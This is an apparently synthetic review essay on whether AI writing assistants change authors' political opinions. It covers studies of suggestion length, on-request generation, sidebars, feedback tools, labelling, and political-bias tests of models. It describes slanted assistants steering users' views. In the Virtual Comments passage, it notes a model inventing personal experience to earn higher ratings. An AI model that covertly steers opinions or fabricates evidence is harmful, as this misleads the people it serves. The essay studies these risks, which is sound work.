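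The resident knows roughly what her friend thinks about buses and can allow for it, but most people in the social media experiment didn't notice that their assistant took a side. Her neighbours have friends with other opinions, whereas thousands of them may use the same assistant. These differences are good reasons to worry about slants that are hidden and widely shared, but weaker reasons to limit length, because a slanted sentence is at least as hard to recognise as a slanted page.

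A limit on length could remove the most legitimate kind of influence, which is persuasion by evidence. A 22-word suggestion can include the claim that free buses help sick people, but little evidence for it. If a resident changes her mind after reading a page about a trial of free buses in another town, she at least knows why, and she can check whether the trial went as described.

Producing text only on request answers the objection better than keeping it short, provided that the author states what she wants. If she opposes free buses and asks for the best case for them, she has invited a challenge to her view. If she presses a key only because she can't finish a sentence, and the generated text favours free buses, she has chosen to see the text but not to have her opinion challenged.

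### Longer text and unchosen claims

A longer generated passage usually contains more claims that the author didn't think of. The chatbots in the 2026 British persuasion experiments made about one checkable claim for every 30 to 50 words. At that rate, a 22-word suggestion would contain at most one claim, and a 150-word post three to five.

Authors also tend to leave long generated passages unedited. Fu and colleagues had people answer letters addressed to politicians, and some could generate a full draft of each reply. In this group's final replies, about three quarters of the text came from the drafts, and the group accepted 26 percent of the drafts without editing.

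But an author who often asks for short suggestions can still see a lot of generated text. Other participants could ask only for short suggestions, and they did so 6.6 times per email, or about once for every 14 words in the finished reply. Each request opened a menu of five suggestions of up to 20 tokens each, so they could have seen as many as 500 words of generated text per email, compared with 74 words in the average full draft. However, some of the suggestions were nearly identical, and people may have skimmed most of them.

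A limit on generated wording also doesn't stop a model from influencing an author's choice of ideas. The LessWrong policy lets authors publish arguments and examples they found with a model's help, without a label, as long as they write the sentences themselves. That suits a forum that wants authors to be able to defend what they post, but it would do little to protect the opinions of someone whose assistant kept suggesting arguments for one side.

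### The amplification ratio

Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose a way to measure how much a tool adds to what its user puts in:

amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input.

The output is the new text or edits that the system produces. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how much information something carries, based on how hard it is to predict. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, among four 2 bits, and among eight 3 bits. Arnold and Kim suspect that tools with a low ratio can keep writers more engaged and in control, but they present the ratio as a measure "in principle" and don't calculate it for any tool.

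Suppose each word of generated text carries 5 bits, so a 24-word suggestion carries 120 bits. An author who can only accept or reject the suggestion contributes at most 1 bit on average, so the ratio of generated bits to hers is at least 120. If she instead picks one of four suggestions, her choice carries up to 2 bits and the ratio can fall to 60.

The result depends heavily on what we count as input. The resident's request for a post against free buses had 15 words, or 75 bits if her words also carry 5 bits each. The 150-word post carries 750 bits, a ratio of 10. By this method, accepting one suggestion amplifies her input 12 times as much as requesting the whole post. If we instead count an entire session in which she types 100 words and accepts two suggestions, she puts in 502 bits and the tool adds 240, a ratio of about 0.5. Counting the whole session seems more sensible for judging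 a finished text, but Arnold and Kim don't specify which method they mean.

With either method, the ratio leaves out text that the author reads and rejects. In the example, offering four suggestions instead of one halves the ratio but raises the amount she has to read from 24 words to 96. Leaving out rejected text is a serious omission if people's attitudes can shift even when they accept none of the suggestions, as they seemed to in the experiment on standardised testing.

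The ratio also treats all words as equally important. Suppose the resident hasn't made up her mind, and the assistant suggests "Free buses are worth trying." She accepts it as her opening sentence and then writes 140 words of her own to support it. The assistant has added 25 bits to her 701, so the ratio is only 0.04, but its suggestion has set the thesis of the post. The amplification ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of how much work the author does but a poor measure of how much the assistant influences what she says.

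### Two prototypes that make the author take part

Arnold and Kim built two tools for revising text, both meant to have a low ratio. With the first, the author asks for a revision as she would ask a chatbot. She gets an empty text box and a few buttons showing what the model might write next, as on a phone keyboard, instead of a finished answer. She builds the revision by tapping the buttons or typing her own words. With three buttons, she has four options at each step, including typing something else, so each tap carries at most 2 bits. A one-word suggestion would then have a ratio of at least 2.5, far below the 120 for accepting a whole sentence.

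In one example, an imaginary Wikipedia editor wants a more engaging introduction to an article about a book. At one point, the buttons offer "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". The exaggeration makes her stop and read the rest of the article to work out what is interesting about the book. She then writes that it presents "a structured approach to thinking".

The second tool highlights words where the author might take the sentence in a different direction, and shows a one-word clue when she moves the pointer over them. It doesn't write anything into the document. In the same example, it highlights "and" and offers "is". The editor realises that the sentence should include more about the book itself, and chooses "describes" instead.

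Only the researchers and a few others have tried these tools, in informal tests. They found both tools useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for larger revisions. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that someone could tap through the predictions without thinking, and that suggestions might influence the opinions of even those who think about each one.

The phone-style tool is also only partly on request, because the author asks once and new suggestions then appear after every word. The Wikipedia example works because the suggestions are bad enough to make the editor stop. A plausible word that favoured one side of a political question would be less likely to do so.

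### Whether asking protects an author's own thoughts

The main argument for generating text only on request is that automatic text can interrupt an author who is still thinking. Mubeen's *The dangers of autocomplete* makes a similar complaint about an editor called Lex, comparing it to someone "foreclosing possibilities before we have even had a chance to consider them". Nielsen (2023) quotes this passage in a post also titled *The dangers of autocomplete*.

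Lex produces text on request, when the author types three plus signs. Its creator, Nathan Baschez, promotes it as a remedy for being stuck. But an author who is stuck may not have formed a thought yet, so her request for text doesn't show that she already knew what she wanted to say.

Some people prefer automatic text for the same reason. *ghostwriter stream completion notes* (2025) describes an editor that offers continuations whenever the writer stops typing for a while, and lets the writer scroll through several. The editor's developer found the continuations useful even when they didn't fit exactly, because they suggested directions to consider when stuck. The interruption may be what makes the tool useful to someone looking for new ideas.

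The experiment about the contaminated city provides better evidence about timing. Having access to the chatbot from the start seemed to narrow people's thinking, even though they had to ask it for every answer. Whether an author has thought about the question before reading generated text probably matters more than whether she requested it.

Producing text only on request could make each suggestion more persuasive. Authors who ask for help have a reason to read the answer carefully, while those annoyed by automatic text may learn to ignore it. The main advantage of this approach may be that authors who know what they want to say can write without seeing any suggestions.

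### What authors give up

Four experiments provide evidence about how shorter or requested suggestions affect writing. The three oldest are partly of historical interest because they used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which wrote much worse than current models.

| | Lehmann and colleagues (2022) | Fu and colleagues (2023) | Dhillon and colleagues (2024) | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 120 | 131 | 176 |
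| Model | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-4o |
| Writing task | Birthday greeting, holiday story | Replies to letters | Argumentative essays | Email, proposal, cover letter |
| Main comparison | Phrases or continuous text | Short suggestions or full drafts | Sentences or paragraphs | Sentences or no AI |
| Who started the text | Mostly the program | The author | The author | The author |
| Attitudes before and after | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

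Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, had people write on their phones in three ways. In one version, the model added a word every second until the writer stopped it. In another, three phrases of 8 to 12 words appeared when the writer had stopped typing for two seconds. The third had no AI. On a five-point scale, median agreement with the statement "I am the author" was 5 without AI, 4 with the phrases and 3 with continuous text. Writers also corrected continuous text far more, pressing backspace an average of 188 times per text, compared with 40 for the phrases. But people thought both forms of AI had influenced their wording to about the same degree. The difference in corrections is partly due to the study's model, GPT-2, which often went off the subject, so text from a current model might need much less correction.

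In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, 120 people who listed politics as a hobby acted as staff in legislators' offices. Each answered three letters, either alone, with short suggestions or with full drafts. People with full drafts finished in 8.5 minutes on average. People with short suggestions took 15.8 minutes, hardly less than the 16.4 minutes of those who wrote alone. They spent almost four minutes of that time choosing between suggestions.

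Another 1,000 people rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies written with full drafts averaged 0.69, those written with short suggestions 0.60 and those written alone 0.57. But people who used short suggestions felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves than people who used full drafts. The writers were replying on behalf of a politician, however, so they had less reason to care whether the replies expressed their own views.

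In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to an opinion post. They recruited people through an American university's health system and had each write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one alone, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. Participants pressed the tab key to see up to five suggestions, each limited to 30 tokens for sentences or 150 for paragraphs.

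Sentence suggestions lowered essay quality by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale compared with writing alone, while paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Only paragraphs made people write faster. The researchers suspect that judging isolated sentences interrupted people's planning, whereas a paragraph gave them a structure to work with. People who didn't write regularly gained the most from paragraphs, at 0.53 points, while professional writers had no clear gain. A strict length limit could therefore do the most harm to people who find it hardest to put an opinion into words.

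Writers' feeling of ownership fell less with suggested sentences than with suggested paragraphs, by 3.7 points rather than 5.7 on a 20-point scale. But the sentences were only a fifth as long as the paragraphs and still caused about two thirds as much loss.

The newest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, used a better model but didn't compare different lengths of generated text. People wrote an email alone, a project proposal with sentences generated on request, and a cover letter with sentences requested from a "coach" called Emma. They rated the assisted tasks as about 0.9 points less demanding than the email on a seven-point scale. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the letter. Quality was 0.28 points lower for the proposal and not clearly different for the letter. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, because each kind of help was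 tested on a different one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the length limit and the request button the same throughout, so their results can't show that either feature helps. They point out that people felt some ownership even though 28 to 31 percent of the text came from the AI. That is compatible with the proposal, but people might have felt just as much ownership with longer or automatic suggestions.

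Short suggestions produced on request seem to make writing feel easier while saving little or no time, and they may lower quality slightly. They may be enough for someone who mainly wants to get past a difficult sentence, but they probably do not keep most of the benefit for someone who wants a better text quickly.

### Feeling like the author and keeping one's opinion

These experiments mostly measured whether people felt the text was theirs, which is weak evidence of whether their opinions changed. The resident could feel that a post was entirely hers even if she had persuaded herself to support free buses while writing it, and she could feel no ownership of a pasted post that matched her opinion exactly.

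For half of their participants, Zhang and colleagues adapted the suggestions to a sample of each person's writing. These participants reported 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although the share of AI text in their work was about five percentage points higher. A slanted suggestion in an author's own style might feel like hers and be harder to notice, so a tool could increase her sense of ownership while also having more influence on her views.

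Dhillon and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of length on attitudes. After each essay, they asked people how much the AI's text had influenced their opinion on the topic. On a 20-point scale, ratings were 5.07 points higher with sentence suggestions than without AI, and 5.91 points higher with paragraph suggestions. They didn't test the difference between these two figures, and with standard errors of about half a point each, it could be chance. If the difference is real, suggestions five times as long produced an increase only about a sixth larger.

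The autocomplete experiments suggested that people are also poor judges of this kind of influence. A writer shown a paragraph may find the AI's influence more obvious without being more influenced. To measure changes in opinion, Dhillon and colleagues would have had to ask writers for their views on each topic before and after writing.

None of the four experiments can show whether shorter suggestions, or suggestions made only on request, are less likely to change an author's mind. Zhang and colleagues recommend both, but they cite research on agency and control as support, not an experiment on attitudes.

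### Short suggestions that changed people's judgments

The strongest evidence against relying on short length alone comes from the testing experiment, in which suggestions of about 24 words changed people's attitudes. The limit in Zhang and colleagues' editor is almost the same, at about 22 words. But the suggestions in the experiment appeared automatically, and no group had to request them. If the proposal protects authors' views at that length, the protection must come mostly from requiring authors to request the text.

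A tighter limit on length might not be enough either. Mina Lee's laboratory at the University of Chicago tested phrases of only a few words in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (2026). The researchers showed 672 people the CVs of two closely matched applicants, Jennifer and John, then took the CVs away and asked for a written evaluation of each. As participants typed, an assistant suggested phrases. For Jennifer, some participants saw phrases about competence, such as "analytical and logical approach", some saw phrases about warmth, such as "warm and friendly", and others saw neutral phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral.

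Participants then recommended a significantly lower salary for Jennifer than for John if they had seen neutral or warm phrases about her, but the gap largely disappeared if they had seen phrases about her competence. The competence phrases also made participants more likely to trust Jennifer to lead a difficult project, but less likely to say they would enjoy working with her.

This is good evidence that very short suggestions can affect a decision made soon after writing, but it may exaggerate the effect on settled opinions. Participants had read about Jennifer only minutes earlier and could no longer check her CV, so they may have taken "confidence in financial math" as a reminder of what it said. The resident, by contrast, knows how often her bus comes because she has waited for it for years. The phrases in this experiment also appeared automatically, so it didn't test the effect of suggestions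 that writers request.

Shorter text may still help, since chatbots restricted to short, slow replies were less persuasive in one experiment. But participants were answering a chatbot rather than writing an opinion text, so the experiment doesn't show how short a suggestion would have to be to avoid influencing an author's opinion.

### An experiment that would test the proposal

Researchers could test both parts of the proposal with a two-by-two experiment. They would randomly assign authors to short or long suggestions, and to suggestions that appear automatically or only when the author presses a key. A fifth group would write without an assistant. All the suggestions would favour the same side of an issue, and each long suggestion would begin with the sentence used in the short version.

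Suppose the average author in each group moved this many points toward the assistant's side on a 100-point scale, compared with the group that wrote alone:

| | Automatic | On request |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 words | 8 | 5 |
| About 20 words | 6 | 3 |

In these invented results, shortening the text reduces the shift by 2 points whether or not the author has to ask for it, and requiring a request reduces it by 3 points at either length. If the short, requested suggestions had produced no shift at all, the two limits together would have reduced the shift by more than the sum of their separate effects. If both groups in the automatic column had moved by 8 points, shortening automatic text would not reduce the shift, and designers could concentrate on requiring a request.

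Researchers should measure opinions a few weeks before the writing, as in the four-issue autocomplete experiment. They should also record how long people take to write and have readers rate the quality of the posts, because few people would use a tool that protected their opinions but wasted their time.

People who have to ask for suggestions will probably see fewer of them, and some will see none. The main analysis should include everyone, even those who never ask, because requiring requests is meant to reduce how much generated text people use. To test whether asking matters in itself, researchers could pair each author who asks for suggestions with one who doesn't, and show the second author suggestions at the same points in her session, so that both see about the same amount of text.

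The experiment would have to be large. The assistants in the social media experiment had an effect of about d = 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that short suggestions halve such an effect, researchers would need about 3,100 people across the four groups with an assistant, or about 1,600 if people's earlier opinions predicted their later ones well (a correlation of 0.7). Testing whether the two limits reinforce each other would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

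Finally, the researchers should ask all participants for their opinions again at least a month later. People easily forget where an idea came from once they have written it up themselves, so short suggestions could influence opinions less than longer text on the day but more a month later.

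## Other designs and model changes meant to protect the author's view

A 22-word suggestion that appears only on request can still favour one side, and an author may read it before she has formed her own view. Designers have proposed other changes to writing tools, such as moving suggestions away from the cursor or replacing them with questions. AI companies are trying to make their models less partisan, and the forum LessWrong requires authors to label AI text. Most tests of these ideas have measured the quality of the writing or how authors felt about it, rather than what authors believed afterwards.

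### Moving suggestions away from the cursor

Autocomplete both helps an author express ideas she already has and gives her new ones. Bhat and colleagues advise designers to separate these two functions. They propose showing suggested text at the cursor only when the author's direction is clear. Ideas that might change her topic, position or framing would appear less often and in a sidebar, where she could read them when she chose.

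Suppose the resident has typed "My bus comes once an hour, so the council should spend the money on". An inline suggestion of "more frequent buses" would save her some typing without changing her argument. If she has typed only "Free buses would", the sentence could still argue for or against free buses, so the tool would keep its suggestions in the sidebar.

Bhat and colleagues don't explain how software would detect a clear direction. It could withhold suggestions until the author is well into a sentence, because her own words limit what can plausibly follow. In the social media experiment, suggestions that finished a participant's own sentence supported the assistant's side less often than suggestions of complete sentences did. Waiting would therefore help, but a slanted model could still steer many half-finished sentences.

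Some writers want a similar division. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of people writing with a humanlike AI agent, participants liked live suggestions when they were short of ideas. When they already had strong ideas, they disliked being influenced, and one wanted the agent "to stay quiet". But an author who is stuck, and so welcomes suggestions most, is also easiest to lead in a new direction. A sidebar is a reasonable compromise, since she can get help without having to read suggestions every time she pauses.

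No experiment seems to have compared how the two positions affect authors' attitudes. The closest evidence is the weaker effect of the list of arguments in the standardised testing experiment, but the list's position on the screen may have had little to do with that result. A sidebar also has the drawback that a busy author may never look at it.

### Offering more than one side

Bhat and colleagues also suggest offering several options, because a single polished completion can feel like the default way to continue. Cues would show how each option would change the surrounding text. The resident might see that one ending turns her sentence into support for free buses, while another keeps it as a complaint about the timetable.

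Generating more options alone wouldn't do much about a slanted model. In the social media experiment, 86 percent of GPT-3's complete sentences supported the assistant's side. If each of three suggestions in a menu independently had that chance of supporting it, all three would do so about 64 percent of the time (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86). To offer a real choice, the tool would have to prompt the model for arguments on different sides.

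Balanced suggestions could still change opinions. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for a position they already held while an AI partner gave them opposing arguments. Their opinions (d = 0.43) and their feelings about the other side (d = 0.33) became less polarised than those of people who wrote an essay without an AI partner. The researchers attribute part of this to the AI's arguments.

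Participants who argued against their own position showed less immediate change in their views. This fits poorly with the theory of self-persuasion, which predicts that making the opposing case should be especially effective. One possible explanation is that the AI's arguments then supported what these participants already believed. The results are only a rough guide to what two-sided autocomplete would do, because they come from conversations and because comparisons that pooled all the AI groups were less conclusive.

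If balanced suggestions work in a similar way, they may move authors toward the middle instead of toward one side. Suppose half of a town's authors rate free buses at 80 and half at 20, and balanced suggestions move everyone 5 points toward 50. The average stays at 50, so a study that compared only averages would find no influence, although every author's opinion had changed. Whether that is a problem depends on why they moved. A supporter has a good reason to become less enthusiastic after learning what free buses would cost, but not after merely reading the same number of sentences for each side.

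Balanced suggestions would probably help most with posts by undecided authors, who might agree with arguments on both sides. An author with a firm opinion could accept only the suggestions that support it and publish a more one-sided post than she could have written alone. However, just reading the other suggestions may affect her attitude.

Showing a suggestion for each side gives authors more to read. If each suggestion is 24 words long, an author who pauses eight times reads about 380 words, which is longer than many opinion posts.

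### Feedback instead of prose

A tool can also leave the writing to the author and respond with questions or comments. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) draws on university writing centres, where tutors help students think about their drafts. Some AI tools already use Socratic questioning, but according to the paper, most still generate or edit text.

In *AI FOR WRITERS*, Chew, Kim and colleagues describe a prototype that offers both kinds of help. They built it at Calvin University as a Microsoft Word add-in with all the AI functions in a sidebar. An author can request a completion of her current thought, a question about her text, a list of useful words, or a rhetorical move (a type of sentence she might write next, such as an example). Each suggestion concerns a single sentence, and the tool never inserts it into the document.

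Nine people tried the tool while writing about 200 words on a subject of their choice. Most used completions more than any other kind of suggestion, but many worried about what this did to their authorship. They had no such worries about the other kinds, and several found the questions thought-provoking. Chew and colleagues conclude that the other kinds are the most promising. However, since most participants favored completions, a tool without them might attract few users. Chew and colleagues also told participants to consult a suggestion for every sentence, so the pilot doesn't show how often they would have wanted one.

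The essayist Gwern proposes a more elaborate form of feedback in *Virtual Comments*. A language model would comment on an author's draft while imitating particular members of LessWrong. Gwern suggests imitating real people because chatbots asked for criticism tend to flatter the author or point out the obvious. The model could produce separate sets of comments on matters such as confusing passages, related work and possible objections, and discard any that it predicted readers would rate poorly. The comments would disappear when the author published the post.

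Gwern also warns that a model aiming for a high rating may invent personal experience or other evidence, because highly rated comments on LessWrong often contain it. A simulated expert might claim to have tried the author's idea a hundred times without success. An author could easily drop a good argument because of such a comment, and since the comments disappear, her readers would never learn why.

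The evidence that AI feedback can improve writing is better. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students revised their essays better when the teaching assistants could use and edit AI-generated feedback than when the teaching assistants wrote all the feedback themselves. But the essays tested knowledge and had detailed rubrics, and a person reviewed the feedback before students saw it, whereas a resident writing about free buses has no rubric or teaching assistant. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to particular passages improved writers' sense of agency and ownership, but this also doesn't show what happened to their opinions.

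AI feedback can also end up in the author's text. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) examined a tool in which three AI personas respond to a writer's first reaction to an issue. One participant would discuss the issue until the AI produced a viewpoint worth adopting, then paste it into the draft and change the tone and transitions. A second wanted the personas to find problems and another model to fix them. A designer could block pasting, but an author could still retype a sentence or ask another chatbot to turn the comments into prose.

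Questions and criticism can steer an author too. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), participants wrote notes and revised them after receiving feedback from GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the note, support and extend it, or rephrase it neutrally. The same note could therefore receive very different feedback depending on an instruction its author never saw.

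A question may even persuade more than a suggested sentence. Suppose a tool asks the resident, "Who would benefit most from free buses?" If this reminds her of her neighbour who walks home from the clinic, the question has set off biased scanning. Asking "How often does your bus come?" would lead her back to her own argument. Neither question states an opinion or would leave AI text in her post for a researcher to find.

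### Writing one's own position first

An author who has already written down her opinion can compare the AI's text with it. A tool could keep its assistant off until she has rated her position and listed her reasons. The multi-persona tool works roughly this way, since the writer starts with her own reaction.

*Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who thought of essay ideas alone before using a language model with people who used the model immediately. On average, those who started alone gave themselves more credit for the result (4.27 compared with 3.37) and gave the model less (4.23 compared with 5.37). These differences are medium to large (d of about 0.6 and 0.8). Some who began with the model said the task had turned into prompt engineering.

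These ratings may be accurate, because people who began alone had probably contributed more. They don't show whether either group's opinions changed. The experiments on the contaminated city and on British political paragraphs are better evidence that starting alone keeps more of the author's own thinking in the text, but neither measured whether it protected the author's attitude.

People who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it, so a tool that asks authors for their opinion before they write could plausibly protect them from a slanted assistant. But the same commitment would make a resident who opposes free buses equally reluctant to respond to good evidence that they have worked elsewhere.

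Authors also may not want to write first and use AI later. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* cites research from 2025 in which AI help did the least harm to perceived authenticity during early exploration of ideas. An author who wants to sound like herself might therefore use AI at the start and write the final text alone, though the reverse order would probably protect her opinion better. Writing first also takes time, which was a disadvantage for people with only ten minutes in the contaminated city experiment, and it is hardest for people who are stuck.

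A lighter version would require authors to write longer requests. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that longer prompts can partly restore the sense of ownership that people lose when writing with AI. "Write a post against free buses" lets the model choose the reasons, while a longer request could include the hourly bus service, the fare the author is willing to pay and her doubts.

### Making the model more even-handed

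Changing the model requires no extra work from the author. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two methods. During training, the company rewards answers that match a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. On its own website, the company gives the model hidden instructions to offer balanced information and avoid unsolicited opinions.

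Anthropic tests the result with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches an issue from opposing sides, for example by asking for persuasive essays about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 66 percent. Different model graders agreed more often than human graders did, but they could still miss the same problems.

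Newer Claude models have scored about the same or slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for two models in April. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without the website's instructions, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer political requests, 2.1 percent compared with 5.1 percent for Mythos 5.

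OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five political perspectives. A model scores the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage and presenting political opinions as the tested model's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, though emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias.

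OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were about politics, for example, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a training method. The researchers pair subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and ask a model to argue for and against each. They measure whether its tone and helpfulness are consistent across the pair. This could detect when a model writes both essays but makes one warmer or more useful.

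A writing assistant can score well on paired requests and still have a slant. Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test, yet Grok often favored one side in the Swedish audit, where the requests were supposedly neutral. The versions and languages may have differed, and the task certainly did. A model that helps both sides equally when authors state their positions can still favor one side when an author doesn't. The paired test also uses short, single requests, so it can't detect a slant that appears over a long writing session or when the model edits someone's draft. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions poorly predicted the slant of their edits.

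Anthropic acknowledges that its test focuses on American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives a reason to test models on other countries' politics too. It presented models with pairs of legally equivalent conflicts involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in a pair 22.3 and 14.2 percent of the time, while every other model did so 2.8 percent of the time or less.

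Even-handedness can also conflict with what an author asks for. Anthropic separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Acknowledging them is useful in an answer to a political question, but if the resident asks for a clear post against free buses, an added paragraph about their benefits could weaken her stated view. Anthropic also notes that companies building on Claude don't have to follow the standards it sets for its own website, so a company that makes a writing tool can give the model different instructions.

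Better training also can't make a model completely neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model can't avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, because even inaction can favour a side, and recommends approximating neutrality instead. For a writing assistant, the clearest example is the choice of which aspects of an issue to cover. Suppose a model writes two equally good essays about free buses, one on how they help poor families and one on how they raise taxes. The model could get a perfect score for even-handedness even though neither essay mentions how often the buses run.

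### Labelling AI text

The labelling policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* is meant to let readers treat a post as testimony, meaning evidence of what its author believes. Each block of AI text has a header that can name the model, and the text inside appears in a different typeface. The site also automatically rejects posts if its detection software finds too much AI writing outside the blocks.

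Authors objected that their work doesn't divide neatly into human and AI text. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini turn them into prose in his style, and edits the result. He thought the rule would force him to label several popular posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of low quality. An administrator replied that light editing of dictated text didn't need a label. But when Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stood by the content, the administrator said people were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true.

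Other members complained that the blocks were too hard to see. Some thought the AI text in the announcement had ended after its first sentence. The site had made the design subtle on purpose, so that readers could check who wrote a passage without constant reminders. Readers learn less from a label that is easy to miss, but a more prominent one would give authors a stronger reason to hide their use of AI.

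The policy covers wording but not ideas. One commenter thought this was backwards, because they cared more about whether AI had supplied the facts than whether it had written the sentences.

Labels come too late to protect the author's view. If an assistant has persuaded the resident to support free buses, putting its sentences in a box shows her neighbours which ones it wrote but doesn't restore her earlier opinion. The policy might still help indirectly by making authors pay attention as they write. One LessWrong member said that having to consider how much of a sentence was Claude's helped with clear thinking.

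*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an editor that shows authors, as they type, how similar their writing is to the AI's. The researchers built it after finding that AI suggestions made people's writing more like the AI's in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, especially when the AI offered a complete answer instead of an outline. In a small follow-up study, participants used the display to monitor how much of the AI's text they had reused and to decide when to paraphrase.

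However, paraphrasing is a weak defence. The resident could reword a suggested argument until the indicator fell and still publish the same argument. Rewording it might also make her more likely to forget that the model suggested it.

### How the designs compare

The table covers tests of whether each design protects the attitudes of people writing opinion texts.

| Design | What it is meant to protect | Tested on authors' attitudes? | Cost to the author |
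|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas in a sidebar, inline text only when the direction is clear | The author's own train of thought | No; a list of arguments had less effect than autocomplete, but it also differed in timing and wording | Has to look for help when stuck |
| Suggestions for opposing sides | A fair choice of arguments | Not in a writing tool; opposing arguments changed opinions in conversation | About twice as much to read |
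| Questions and comments | The author's own reasons and wording | No; one trial found better student revisions | Has to write every sentence |
| Own position first | Ideas formed before seeing AI text | No; studies measured essays and credit | More time, and a harder start |
| Even-handed model | Equal treatment of political sides | No; developers grade the model's answers | No extra work, but possibly unwanted caveats |
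| Labels on AI text | Readers' knowledge of who wrote what | No | Has to keep track of sources, and may put readers off |
| Live similarity display | The author's awareness of what she has reused | No | A distraction while writing |
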